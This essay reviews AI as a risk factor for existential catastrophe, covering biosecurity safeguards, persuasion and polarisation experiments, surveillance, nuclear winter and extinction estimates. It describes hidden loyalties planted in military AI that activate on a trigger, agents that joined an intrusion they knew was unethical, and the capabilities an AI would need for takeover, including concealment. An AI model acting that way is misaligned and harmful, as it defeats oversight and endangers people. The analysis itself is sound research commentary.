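Controls on the models themselves also get in the way of useful research, since the knowledge needed to make a pathogen more dangerous can help develop a vaccine. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic now blocks about 85% fewer biology requests, because it had been stopping too much harmless work. It still blocks requests in fields such as virology and toxicology that have dangerous uses. The large developers also let vetted researchers use more advanced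 capabilities, which is probably a better compromise than one rule for everybody, provided the vetting works.

AI can also help defenders directly. The company Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, which could be useful in a remote clinic. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up work on vaccines and medicines and to prevent misuse. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

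How much AI could shorten a pandemic depends on which stage of the response causes the delay. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days in January 2020, but people outside trials did not receive it until December, so a faster design would have made almost no difference. AI would also have to speed up clinical trials and manufacturing, and the public would have to trust the vaccine. An early warning may help more, because an outbreak is much easier to contain when only a few dozen people are infected.

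Both surveys and the trial dealt with language models, so the forecasts leave out specialised biological models, which can help to design working viruses. Scientists have already used these models to create viruses that kill bacteria and may become treatments for infections. The models are often small enough to run without a large company's computers, which makes access to them harder to control.

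### Misuse and risk factors

An attacker who uses AI to make a pathogen is misusing it, and AI is also a risk factor if its help makes an epidemic more likely. AI would normally be a contributing cause, as in AI-assisted hacking. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* stated in October 2026 that there was no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself.

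The forecast does not measure existential risk. A global catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's population, would require about 8,000 times as many deaths as an epidemic that killed 100,000 people. Whether any pandemic could permanently end humanity's prospects is a separate question.

Misuse can be hard to recognise even with the full conversation available. In September, Anthropic blocked researchers whose work "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Báo Gia Lai's *Anthropic cảnh báo nguy cơ AI bị lợi dụng* reports that Anthropic described five cases over about nine months, and that a 30-day review found around 35 worrying research projects. Anthropic could not always tell whether the users meant harm, because scientists also study how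 viruses become more dangerous in order to prepare for them.

An AI-assisted epidemic could also start by accident, and the second survey counted accidental releases as human-caused. If AI made research on dangerous viruses cheaper and more laboratories took it up, leaks could increase even without a malicious user or faulty model. Testing whether a chatbot refuses terrorists, or running a trial with novices, would not detect this structural risk.

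## AI and the institutions that must respond

A disaster does more damage when the institutions that should contain it fail. AI could contribute to such a failure by leaving the public so misinformed and divided that governments cannot act. It could also make a government so powerful that nobody can correct its mistakes or remove it. Researchers have run large experiments on misinformation and division, while the evidence on concentrated power comes mostly from history and a few studies of surveillance.

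### From a feed to a failed response

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a route from social media to existential risk in which AI changes what people see and believe, their beliefs affect whether they trust institutions and each other, and this trust affects what governments can do in a crisis. The effect can shrink at every step. If AI changes what one person in ten believes about a disease, and a tenth of those people therefore ignore official advice, only 1% of the public behaves differently. Each step needs its own evidence, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mostly give examples. They describe how the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation, used Facebook's feed in 2016 to build large groups of like-minded users and then gradually made them more vulnerable to disinformation. This shows that propagandists can exploit a recommender system, but not that they changed many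 minds. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Russian propaganda on Twitter during the 2016 US election and found no meaningful relationship between seeing it and changes in people's attitudes or votes.

### Whether feeds divide people

The largest experiments on social media feeds took place during the 2020 American election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though less uncivil content on Facebook. After three months, neither their political knowledge nor their hostility towards the other party (affective polarisation) had changed significantly.

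Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the echo chamber idea more directly with 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, the treatment group saw fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics (36% of their feeds, compared with 54% in the control group). None of the eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance changed measurably, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, roughly enough to move a person from the middle of the population to the 55th percentile. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Andy Guess, describes another experiment in the project, in which showing users fewer reshared posts did not change their political attitudes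 either.

These experiments changed the order or the sources of posts, so people may have seen about as much hostility as before. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) directly changed how much hostility people saw. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 American users of X, who installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four counted as hostile. After three days without changes, some participants saw fewer hostile posts for a week and others saw more.

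People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Northeastern University also reports a change of about 2 points in each direction for the final version of the study, published in *Science* in 2025. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that American partisans took about three years to grow this much colder towards each other. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so the study doesn't show that the effect lasts as long as this comparison suggests. Participants who saw more hostile posts also felt angrier and sadder while scrolling, but those effects had disappeared by the final survey.

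Participants in the study by Piccardi and colleagues saw far more politics than those in the earlier research, which may explain why Piccardi and colleagues found an effect and the earlier researchers did not. About a third of the posts they viewed were about political or social issues, partly because the researchers had excluded people who saw hardly any such posts. For the typical Facebook user in 2020, the share was about 7%. If this explanation is right, feeds affect hostility mainly among people who already follow politics closely. Such people are a minority, but they include many activists, journalists and legislators.

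Another possible explanation is that the 2020 experiments started too late. Most participants had used the platforms for years, so turning off the algorithm might not have undone what it had already changed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this with 4,965 American X users in the summer of 2023. They paid people to use either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and compared the results by which feed each person had used before.

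As in 2020, turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes. But people who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several questions. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was off, which could explain why turning it off had so little effect.

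Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarisation in either direction. The opinion changes they found come from the roughly 1,200 participants who had been using the chronological feed, a minority who may differ from other users. Their result is better evidence that a feed can change public opinion about a war than that it makes people hate each other.

Feeds can therefore influence political attitudes, but they are unlikely to be the main reason for America's political divisions, which began to deepen before social media existed. In 2017, Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that polarisation had grown most among the oldest Americans, who used the internet least. Nearly all the experiments above took place in the United States, so they might miss harm in a country where people depend on one platform for news and have few independent newspapers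 to check it against.

### Chatbots that argue

A chatbot can answer a person's objections one by one, unlike a social media feed, which chooses among existing posts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. Additional training for persuasion and instructions to use many facts increased persuasiveness the most, while tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, but around 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate.

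*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments had 6,923 participants, most of whom discussed British policy questions by text. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

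The debaters then spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it and see what it would have written in their place, but their results did not improve significantly. But the AI lost its entire advantage when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it answered in less than a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. It could therefore make about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 under these limits.

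Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people's sense that the AI had made things up was almost unrelated to how much it had made up. This is worrying for a pandemic or a war, when people have many questions and few established facts to check the answers against.

AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the neutral chat. Professional canvassers, from a company that had raised money for the same charity for seven years, increased it by less than 7 pence.

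However, most of the effect on opinions did not last. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. If a campaign persuaded a tenth of all voters to have one such conversation, and they responded like the participants, average opinion would move by about 1.3 points at first and 0.2 points ten months later. Getting a tenth of voters to chat for a quarter of an hour would also be hard, since Hackenburg and colleagues had to pay people to take part.

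Emergencies are different because even a brief change of opinion may matter, for example if it leads someone to ignore an evacuation order. People may also start the conversation themselves by asking a chatbot they already use what is happening. That would give the company behind the chatbot, and any government able to pressure the company, great influence over how the public reacts.

AI's ability to change people's beliefs could also help institutions respond. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. The model responded to the evidence each person gave, and belief fell by about 20% on average, a reduction that was still present two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found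 none of them false. A chatbot could talk with every parent worried about vaccines, which health ministries rarely have enough staff to do.

Other experiments show that AI can also talk people into believing conspiracy theories. These experiments show that AI is a powerful tool for persuasion, but they give no reason to assume that people spreading falsehoods will use it more than doctors will. Whether persuasive AI would help or hinder a response therefore depends on who uses it, how many people they reach and whether anyone checks the facts.

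### Fakes and the liar's dividend

Convincing AI-made fakes fool people and also make real evidence easier to deny. A politician caught on tape can claim the recording was made with AI. Researchers call this the liar's dividend.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians can regain support by denying true stories about their misconduct in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real misconduct by politicians and then read a made-up response. In some versions, the politician called the story false or blamed opponents for spreading it. These denials won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, and worked better than an apology or silence. They mostly failed when participants had seen a video. The denials did not reduce general trust in the media.

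The result for video is reassuring, but the experiments took place before anyone could easily make realistic video with AI. People may be less willing to trust a recording today. In a 2022 study, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve real political videos and did not help them recognise fake ones. A government campaign against fakes could therefore make the government's own warnings less believable.

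Fake videos may leave viewers unsure more often than they deceive them. In 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick published an experiment in which 2,005 British participants watched a fake video of Barack Obama. About 16% believed it and about a third were unsure. Those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. An enemy might be able to slow an evacuation with a fake order to stay at home even if nobody believed it, as long as enough people waited to find out which order was real.

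Felix Simon and Sacha Altay think such fears go beyond the evidence. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), they examine predictions that generative AI would disrupt the many elections of 2024. They argue that false information was already plentiful but few people are willing to pay attention to it, and producing more does not change that. Most people see little of it and get their news mainly from familiar sources, and those who seek it out usually already hold the opinions it supports. They add that changing anyone's vote is hard, whether a person or an AI writes the message.

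Evidence from 2024 mostly supports them. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year. Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, looked at 78 political uses of AI and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI.

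Simon and Altay's case is strong for elections but weaker for emergencies. Campaigns last for months, both sides have staff to expose fakes, and most voters chose a party long ago. In the first hours of an outbreak or an attack, people have no settled opinion and urgently want news, so attention is not scarce. Meta's figure also covers only fakes that someone caught, and AI-made video has improved greatly since 2024. They have shown that one confident prediction was wrong, and anyone who makes the same prediction about the next pandemic should explain why it would turn out differently.

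### What distrust does in a crisis

The best evidence on how trust affects a disaster comes from COVID-19. A 2022 study in *The Lancet* compared infection rates in 177 countries and territories. Countries whose people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections, even after adjustment for differences such as age and income. The researchers calculated that if people in every country had trusted their government at least as much as Danes do, the world might have had 13% fewer infections. With Danish levels of trust between people, the reduction might have been 40%.

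These figures are valid only if trust caused the difference. Countries with high trust also tend to have competent governments and good sick pay, and the effects of these are hard to separate from the effect of trust. Trust between people appears to matter more than trust in government, but most experiments on AI measure opinions about parties and policies.

Misinformation can affect vaccination more directly. Sahil Loomba and colleagues showed 8,000 people in Britain and the United States either false or accurate claims about COVID-19 vaccines. The false claims reduced the share who would definitely accept a vaccine by about 6 percentage points. But the most harmful material may be true. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) estimated that vaccine posts on Facebook that fact-checkers had not flagged did 46 times as much harm as flagged posts. One of the most viewed unflagged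 posts was a newspaper report that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination. The report was neither fabricated nor written by a language model, though a recommender system may have helped it spread.

Even a small change in behaviour can matter a great deal near a threshold. Suppose each person infected with a virus would infect $R_0$ others if nobody were immune, and a vaccine prevents infection in a share $e$ of those who take it. If a share $v$ of the population takes it, each case leads on average to

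$$R = R_0(1 - ev)$$

further cases. An outbreak shrinks if $R$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. With $R_0 = 5$ and $e = 0.95$, vaccinating 85% of people gives $R = 0.96$, while vaccinating 83% gives 1.06. If a third of the population saw false claims that reduced their vaccination rate by 6 points, the overall rate would fall by those 2 points. In most situations 2 points would make little difference, but here they decide whether the outbreak dies out. This simple model ignores how people cluster together, and in reality those who refuse vaccines often live near each other, which makes outbreaks easier to start.

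Political division also showed up in death rates. Jacob Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied more than 500,000 deaths in Florida and Ohio. After vaccines became available to all adults, the excess death rate was 43% higher among registered Republicans than among registered Democrats. The researchers did not know who had taken the vaccine, so other differences may explain part of the gap, and they did not study why the parties' supporters behaved differently. Politicians and television presenters could have produced much of the division without AI.

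COVID-19 may be a poor guide to a disaster that threatens humanity's future. It killed fewer than one in a hundred of the people it infected, so many people saw no one close to them die and could doubt the danger. If a virus killed a third of those infected, far more people would stay at home whatever they thought of the government. Distrust of the government could still do harm in the first weeks, when few people have died and a quick response matters most.

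The public has less influence on how a nuclear crisis ends than on climate policy, because a few officials make the main decisions within hours. Distrust and division matter more before a crisis, when governments negotiate arms control, or afterwards, when survivors have to share food. Climate policy needs political support for decades. The United States has twice left the Paris climate agreement after the presidency changed parties, which shows that division can undo a policy, but not that feeds or chatbots caused the division.

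Every link has some evidence behind it, but the evidence comes from different people in different situations. The experiments on AI measured individuals' attitudes and small donations. The studies of COVID-19 measured infections and deaths but did not isolate AI. Nobody has yet shown that an institution failed in a crisis because of AI, and finding out would require measuring the institution's response. AI's effect on public trust is a plausible risk factor, but the experiments so far give little reason to think it is a large one.

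### Surveillance and the survival of regimes

A government can also respond badly because nobody can challenge it. Mass surveillance once required a huge number of people. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or about one for every 180 citizens, and a much larger network of informants, but it still could not listen to every telephone call. Software can now transcribe calls, recognise faces and summarise messages, so a much smaller force could watch a whole population and arrest organisers before a protest begins.

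*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, has some of the best evidence that facial recognition helps governments suppress protest. They compared records of protests in China with local governments' purchases of the technology, and found that local governments bought more of it after unrest. Protests are normally more likely in good weather, but this effect was weaker in places that had already bought more facial recognition. Comparing places under similar weather helps rule out that these places were just calmer. The companies that sold the technology also went on to develop more products, so repression and innovation supported each other.

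Fewer protests do not necessarily mean that a regime lasts longer. *The Digital Dictators* (2020), by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, found that 37 of 91 dictatorships collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and that those that survived used more digital repression on average. But stable and wealthy regimes can also afford more technology, so repression may not be why they survived. The paper's measure also includes internet shutdowns and censorship, which do not require AI. No study seems to have isolated AI's effect on how long regimes last.

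AI may mislead a dictator. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts argued in 2023 that censorship damages the data that surveillance systems depend on. When people are afraid to say what they think, software that learns from their posts cannot easily tell loyal citizens from frightened ones. A ruler might then believe the country is calm until a revolt begins. Poor data of this kind limits the prediction of unrest more than the tracking of known opponents, because facial recognition does not depend on what people post.

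Surveillance can also change how a government treats people it isn't targeting. In a 2021 study of Chinese counties, Xu Xu found that local governments arrested more activists and spent less on public services after digital surveillance expanded. They could identify the people most likely to cause trouble, so they had less need to keep the whole population content. This looks like an early, partial version of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

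### Coups without soldiers

A ruler who can identify every opponent still needs people to arrest them. During the 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Officials can refuse as well. In 1973, two leaders of the US Justice Department left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. A third official did dismiss him, but the public outcry helped end Nixon's presidency.

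In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection. Someone who seizes power has always needed many people to cooperate. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, police officers and civil servants, a small group could manage without them. Davidson and his co-authors worry about three developments in particular:

- A head of state or company chief could order AI systems that are openly loyal to that person, rather than to the law.
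- Developers could build a hidden loyalty into AI systems that other people then use, including the armed forces.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

A hidden loyalty in military AI would be a new kind of danger because it could allow a coup with hardly any accomplices. A general who plans a coup has to recruit other officers, any of whom might report him. With AI, someone could instead secretly alter a model to obey them before the army installed it on thousands of drones. Testing might not reveal the change, because the system could behave normally until it received a particular signal.

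The argument mostly concerns AI that outperforms people at many of these jobs, and robots that can replace them in the street. Today's armed forces still need people to repair vehicles, guard buildings and control crowds, and those people can refuse. But an army could create the conditions for a coup long before such AI and robots exist, for instance by buying drones that obey whoever holds a password. Machines can also fail to refuse. In the July 2026 intrusion, agents recognised the attack as unethical and joined it anyway.

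Davidson and his co-authors suggest that AI developers and governments should agree on rules against helping with coups, build AI that follows these rules, and let outsiders check it for hidden loyalties. They also want several bodies to share control of military AI, so that no single official can direct all of it. These precautions seem worthwhile even if the chance of a coup is small, because they cost little compared with the systems themselves. But it is hard to decide who should tell the AI what is lawful. A system that refuses every order it considers illegal could hamper an elected government during a real emergency, and a ruler who controls the courts could have almost any order declared legal.

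### How repression could become permanent

A worldwide, permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe because neither its subjects nor their descendants could correct its moral mistakes or choose another way of life. Grey and Segerie classify authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people as catastrophic but not existential. No government has come close to worldwide or permanent rule. Dictatorships have ended because the ruler died without a strong successor, allies turned on each other, the economy failed, the public revolted or a foreign army invaded. Surveillance and obedient machines could make revolts and palace coups much harder, but they would help less with a failing economy or a disputed succession. A worldwide regime would have no foreign enemies, but it would first have to defeat or absorb several nuclear-armed states.

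A simple calculation shows how far a long-lived regime is from a permanent one. If a regime has a constant chance $h$ of collapsing each year, the probability that it survives for $T$ years is

$$\Pr(\text{survival}) = (1-h)^T$$

With a 2% chance of collapse each year, a regime has about a 13% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If AI cut the yearly chance to 0.2%, the regime would have an 82% chance of lasting a century, but still only about a 14% chance of lasting a thousand years. To last indefinitely, it would need a yearly chance of collapse that kept falling towards zero. Evidence that cameras reduce protests in Chinese cities supports a modest fall in the yearly chance of collapse, which is far short of a continuing decline towards zero.

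The economist Bryan Caplan, who discussed lasting totalitarianism in 2008, thought that succession and the example of freer countries had most often weakened such regimes from within. More advanced AI might remove the first weakness, since a ruler could give it fixed instructions to enforce the same policies after his death. A world government might remove the second by leaving no freer countries outside it. But the AI would have to work reliably for centuries without anyone able to change it, and no existing system comes close to that.

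Even temporary repression can make other disasters worse. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a dangerous new illness, which turned out to be COVID-19. He had sent the warning to a private chat group, and it became public only because people shared screenshots. An AI system that read every message and deleted such warnings within seconds could delay the response past the days when an outbreak is easiest to contain.

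## From disaster to existential catastrophe

If AI makes a nuclear war or a pandemic more likely, it adds to existential risk only if that disaster could end humanity's long-term potential. For a given hazard,

$$\Pr(\text{existential catastrophe}) = \Pr(\text{disaster}) \times \Pr(\text{existential catastrophe} \mid \text{disaster})$$

Nearly all the evidence on AI and these hazards concerns the probability of a disaster. The probability that a disaster would then become an existential catastrophe depends on things like how high smoke rises and how many people live on remote islands, and it may be very small.

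### Nuclear winter

The largest danger from a nuclear war may be smoke. Explosions over cities start fires, which can merge into a firestorm if there is enough fuel. The hot air then carries soot upwards. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, explains that rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years. It blocks sunlight, so the land below cools quickly and rainfall changes within about two weeks. The ozone layer also thins, and the oceans could stay colder for decades after the smoke has gone. Harvests could fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

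*Global food insecurity and famine* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) estimates how many people would starve after six hypothetical nuclear wars, which put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Famine after the smallest war would kill about 255 million people. A larger war between India and Pakistan could starve more than 2 billion, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. According to CBS News' *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia*, the US-Russia scenario involves 4,400 weapons and 360 million direct deaths, so famine would kill about fourteen times as many people as the attacks.

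These figures assume that international trade stops and that all survivors get just enough to eat. People might instead hoard food, which would raise the number of deaths, or keep trading and find other things to eat, which would lower it. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes research on foods that could replace lost harvests, but hardly anyone has tested them in the field under nuclear-winter conditions.

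Scientists also disagree about whether the soot would reach the upper atmosphere, though they largely agree that the world would cool substantially if a lot of it did (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). Researchers at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, generally do not. Ross suspects that institutional interests play a part, because severe cooling would make a nuclear first strike self-defeating even if the enemy never fired back. That may be true, but it isn't evidence about how high the smoke would rise, and Ross accepts that the technical uncertainties are real.

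The National Academies found the greatest uncertainty in how cities would burn and how societies would respond. Modern buildings contain different materials from those that burned in the Second World War, and a blast can put out flames while leaving rubble that smoulders and later catches fire. The review also found that many earlier studies assumed wars too large for today's arsenals. The review's largest scenario uses 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as the worst case in Xia and colleagues' study. A United Nations panel is expected to report on the subject in 2027.

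Neither side of this dispute predicts extinction, and even the worst scenario leaves a billion or more people alive. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes a 2025 RAND study in which he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, looked for ways AI could kill every human. They concluded that an AI controlling all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably still not kill everyone. The warheads could not produce as much ash as the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few of them to irradiate all usable farmland.

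Geography also makes a famine less likely to become an existential catastrophe, because it would have to kill people in every country, including remote ones that normally export food. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* considers how New Zealand could feed its population with frost-resistant crops during a nuclear winter, even if all its foreign trade stopped.

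### Estimates of an extinction-level war

Another approach is to extrapolate from past wars. Stephen Clare, who later wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of great-power conflict, put the chance of a great-power war before 2100 at about 45% and the chance of an extinction-level war at about 1%.

To get the first figure, Clare started from a historical average of about two great-power wars per century, or 2% a year. At that rate, the world had only a 21% chance of avoiding one from 1945 to 2022. The long peace could have been luck, but it is some evidence that such wars have become rarer. Clare gave 35% credence to an unchanged rate and 65% to a rate four-fifths lower. Over the next 77 years, the chance of such a war would be 79% in the first case and 27% in the second, which gives a weighted average of 45%.

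The 1% figure relies on a statistical model by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who fitted a power law to the battle deaths in wars since 1816. Under a power law, very large wars are rare, but their probability falls slowly as their size increases. In his model, a given war has about a 1 in 200 chance of causing at least twice as many battle deaths as the Second World War, and a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing 8 billion battle deaths. The larger war would be some 250 times as deadly but only about 17 times less likely. Clare doubled the 1 in 3,300 chance to allow for civilian deaths, assumed one war every two years, and reduced the risk for the case where the long peace is not just luck.

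Clare is more cautious in his later profile for 80,000 Hours. Braumoeller's model implies a 1.5% chance of extinction when applied to 50 wars over the next century. Clare thinks this is too high, because leaders would have every reason to stop a war before it killed everyone, and a conventional war could hardly grow to more than 100 times the size of the Second World War. He estimates a 0.05% to 2% chance of an existential catastrophe caused directly by war. 80,000 Hours puts the risk from nuclear weapons alone at about 0.01%, a tenth of Ord's estimate.

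A critic of Clare's original estimate reanalysed the historical data on war deaths and got a far lower figure.

| | Clare | The critic |
|---|---|---|
| What the model measures | Deaths per war | Deaths per year as a share of world population |
| Data used | All wars since 1816 | The deadliest tenth of years since 1816 |
| Shape of the curve | Power law | Median of the 100 best-fitting curves |
| Chance of extinction per year | About 1 in 8,000 | About 1 in 16 trillion |

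Almost all of the gap comes from the shape of the curve. When the critic fitted a power law to the deadliest years, he or she got almost the same annual risk as Clare. Many other curves fit the recorded wars about as well but fall much faster for deadlier wars, and some give no chance of a war that kills everyone.

We cannot determine from the historical record which curve is right. The critic found 102 curves that fitted the data almost perfectly, and they gave annual probabilities of extinction between zero and 15.7%. In the worst year on record, 0.15% of the world's population died as combatants, so any estimate of extinction has to extrapolate hundreds of times beyond the data. Aaron Clauset, who studies the statistics of war, told the critic that nobody should believe such calculations are accurate that far out. He also warned that data from a true power law can appear to bend downwards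 because there are so few very large wars.

The figure of 1 in 16 trillion is therefore not good evidence that we are safe. Most of the data comes from wars fought without nuclear weapons, and the critic accepts that knowledge about weapons could justify a higher estimate. But Clare's 1% assumes that a pattern found in much smaller wars also holds for wars large enough to kill everyone, and research on nuclear winter gives little support for that. Five experienced forecasters who reviewed his estimate put the chance at 0.1%.

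### Pandemics that leave no viable population

A pandemic does not destroy farms or buildings, so to cause extinction directly it would have to kill almost everyone. Suppose it infects a share $a$ of the world's $N$ people and kills a share $f$ of those infected. The number of survivors is

$$S = N(1 - af)$$

In a world of 8 billion people, a pathogen that infected everyone and killed 99.99% of them would leave 800,000 survivors. One that killed everyone it infected but missed one person in a million would leave 8,000. Scientific American puts the minimum number of people who could eventually revive the species at a few thousand. The survivors would need to find each other, however. If 99.99% of people died, a city of a million would have only about 100 survivors, but they would have the city's tools and remaining food.

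A disease would leave no viable population only if it were almost always fatal and vaccines and treatments failed or came too late. It would also have to reach islands, ships and polar research stations, most of which would refuse visitors once they learned of the outbreak. It could do this most easily by spreading before anyone noticed it. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) describes a "stealth" scenario in which a pathogen with a long incubation period infects most of humanity before people fall ill. Many people would still be uninfected when the first symptoms appeared.

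Vermeer's team considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. They thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with close to 100% lethality, and that AI could help spread it around the world quickly. The main obstacle was again that some communities would isolate themselves, so an AI system would have to infect them or kill them in some other way.

Epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries may have killed 90% of the indigenous population. They are only a partial precedent for existential catastrophe. They involved several diseases, struck people with little immunity during a conquest, and still left survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction.

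Engineered pathogens are harder to judge. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie called the likelihood of full extinction from them "extremely low" in 2017, while Ord's estimate for the next century is 1 in 30. Ord's figure is higher partly because it also counts unrecoverable collapse, but the philosopher David Thorstad has criticised it as too high.

Some attackers would not want to kill everyone. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, hoped to wipe out all of humanity except its own several thousand members, who were possibly numerous enough to form a viable population.

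Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses, could be an exception to much of this reasoning. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating them, because they might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and few natural predators could eat them. A remote island that can turn away infected visitors would have much more trouble keeping out bacteria that live in soil and wild animals. If AI speeds up this kind of biology, it could affect existential risk much more than it would by helping someone make a known virus. The trials of AI's help with laboratory work have not measured whether it does.

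### What an AI system would have to do

Vermeer's team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as extinction.

The study also examined climate change, alongside nuclear weapons and pathogens. Ordinary warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world produces every year, could leave nowhere on Earth fit for people to live. Someone would have to build a huge chemical industry to make that much and hide it from international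 monitors, so this risk has almost nothing to do with emissions from data centres.

The team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of killing everyone
- control of the physical systems involved, such as missiles or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people, since it would still have to kill the survivors after society collapsed.

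The attempt would fail if the AI system lacked any of the four capabilities. According to Vermeer, none of the scenarios could happen by accident, although he thinks developers could unintentionally create a system with all four.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI system that had permanently taken control could spend as long as it needed finding the last survivors. This is a good objection if the danger is a takeover. It does not help the argument that today's AI is a risk factor, because if AI only makes a war or an epidemic more likely, nobody is left afterwards with a plan to kill the survivors. RAND's findings are therefore a bigger problem for the risk-factor view than for the view that AI itself is the main danger.

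### Whether survivors would rebuild

A disaster could kill far fewer people than extinction would and still be existential if civilisation never recovered. RAND's study leaves this possibility out, and there is much less research on it than on nuclear winter.

The best reason to expect recovery is that people have built civilisations before, with much less to start from. Farming arose independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. Survivors of a modern collapse would already have domesticated crops and animals, some books, and refined metal they could take from ruins. One group that rebuilt could spread, so not every group would have to succeed.

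Survivors would also have plenty of time to rebuild. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long humans and their close relatives have survived, that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in a given year. At that rate, the risk over 10,000 years of rebuilding would be just over 1% at most. A small population in a damaged climate would be more vulnerable, but the risk would have to be many times higher to make recovery unlikely.

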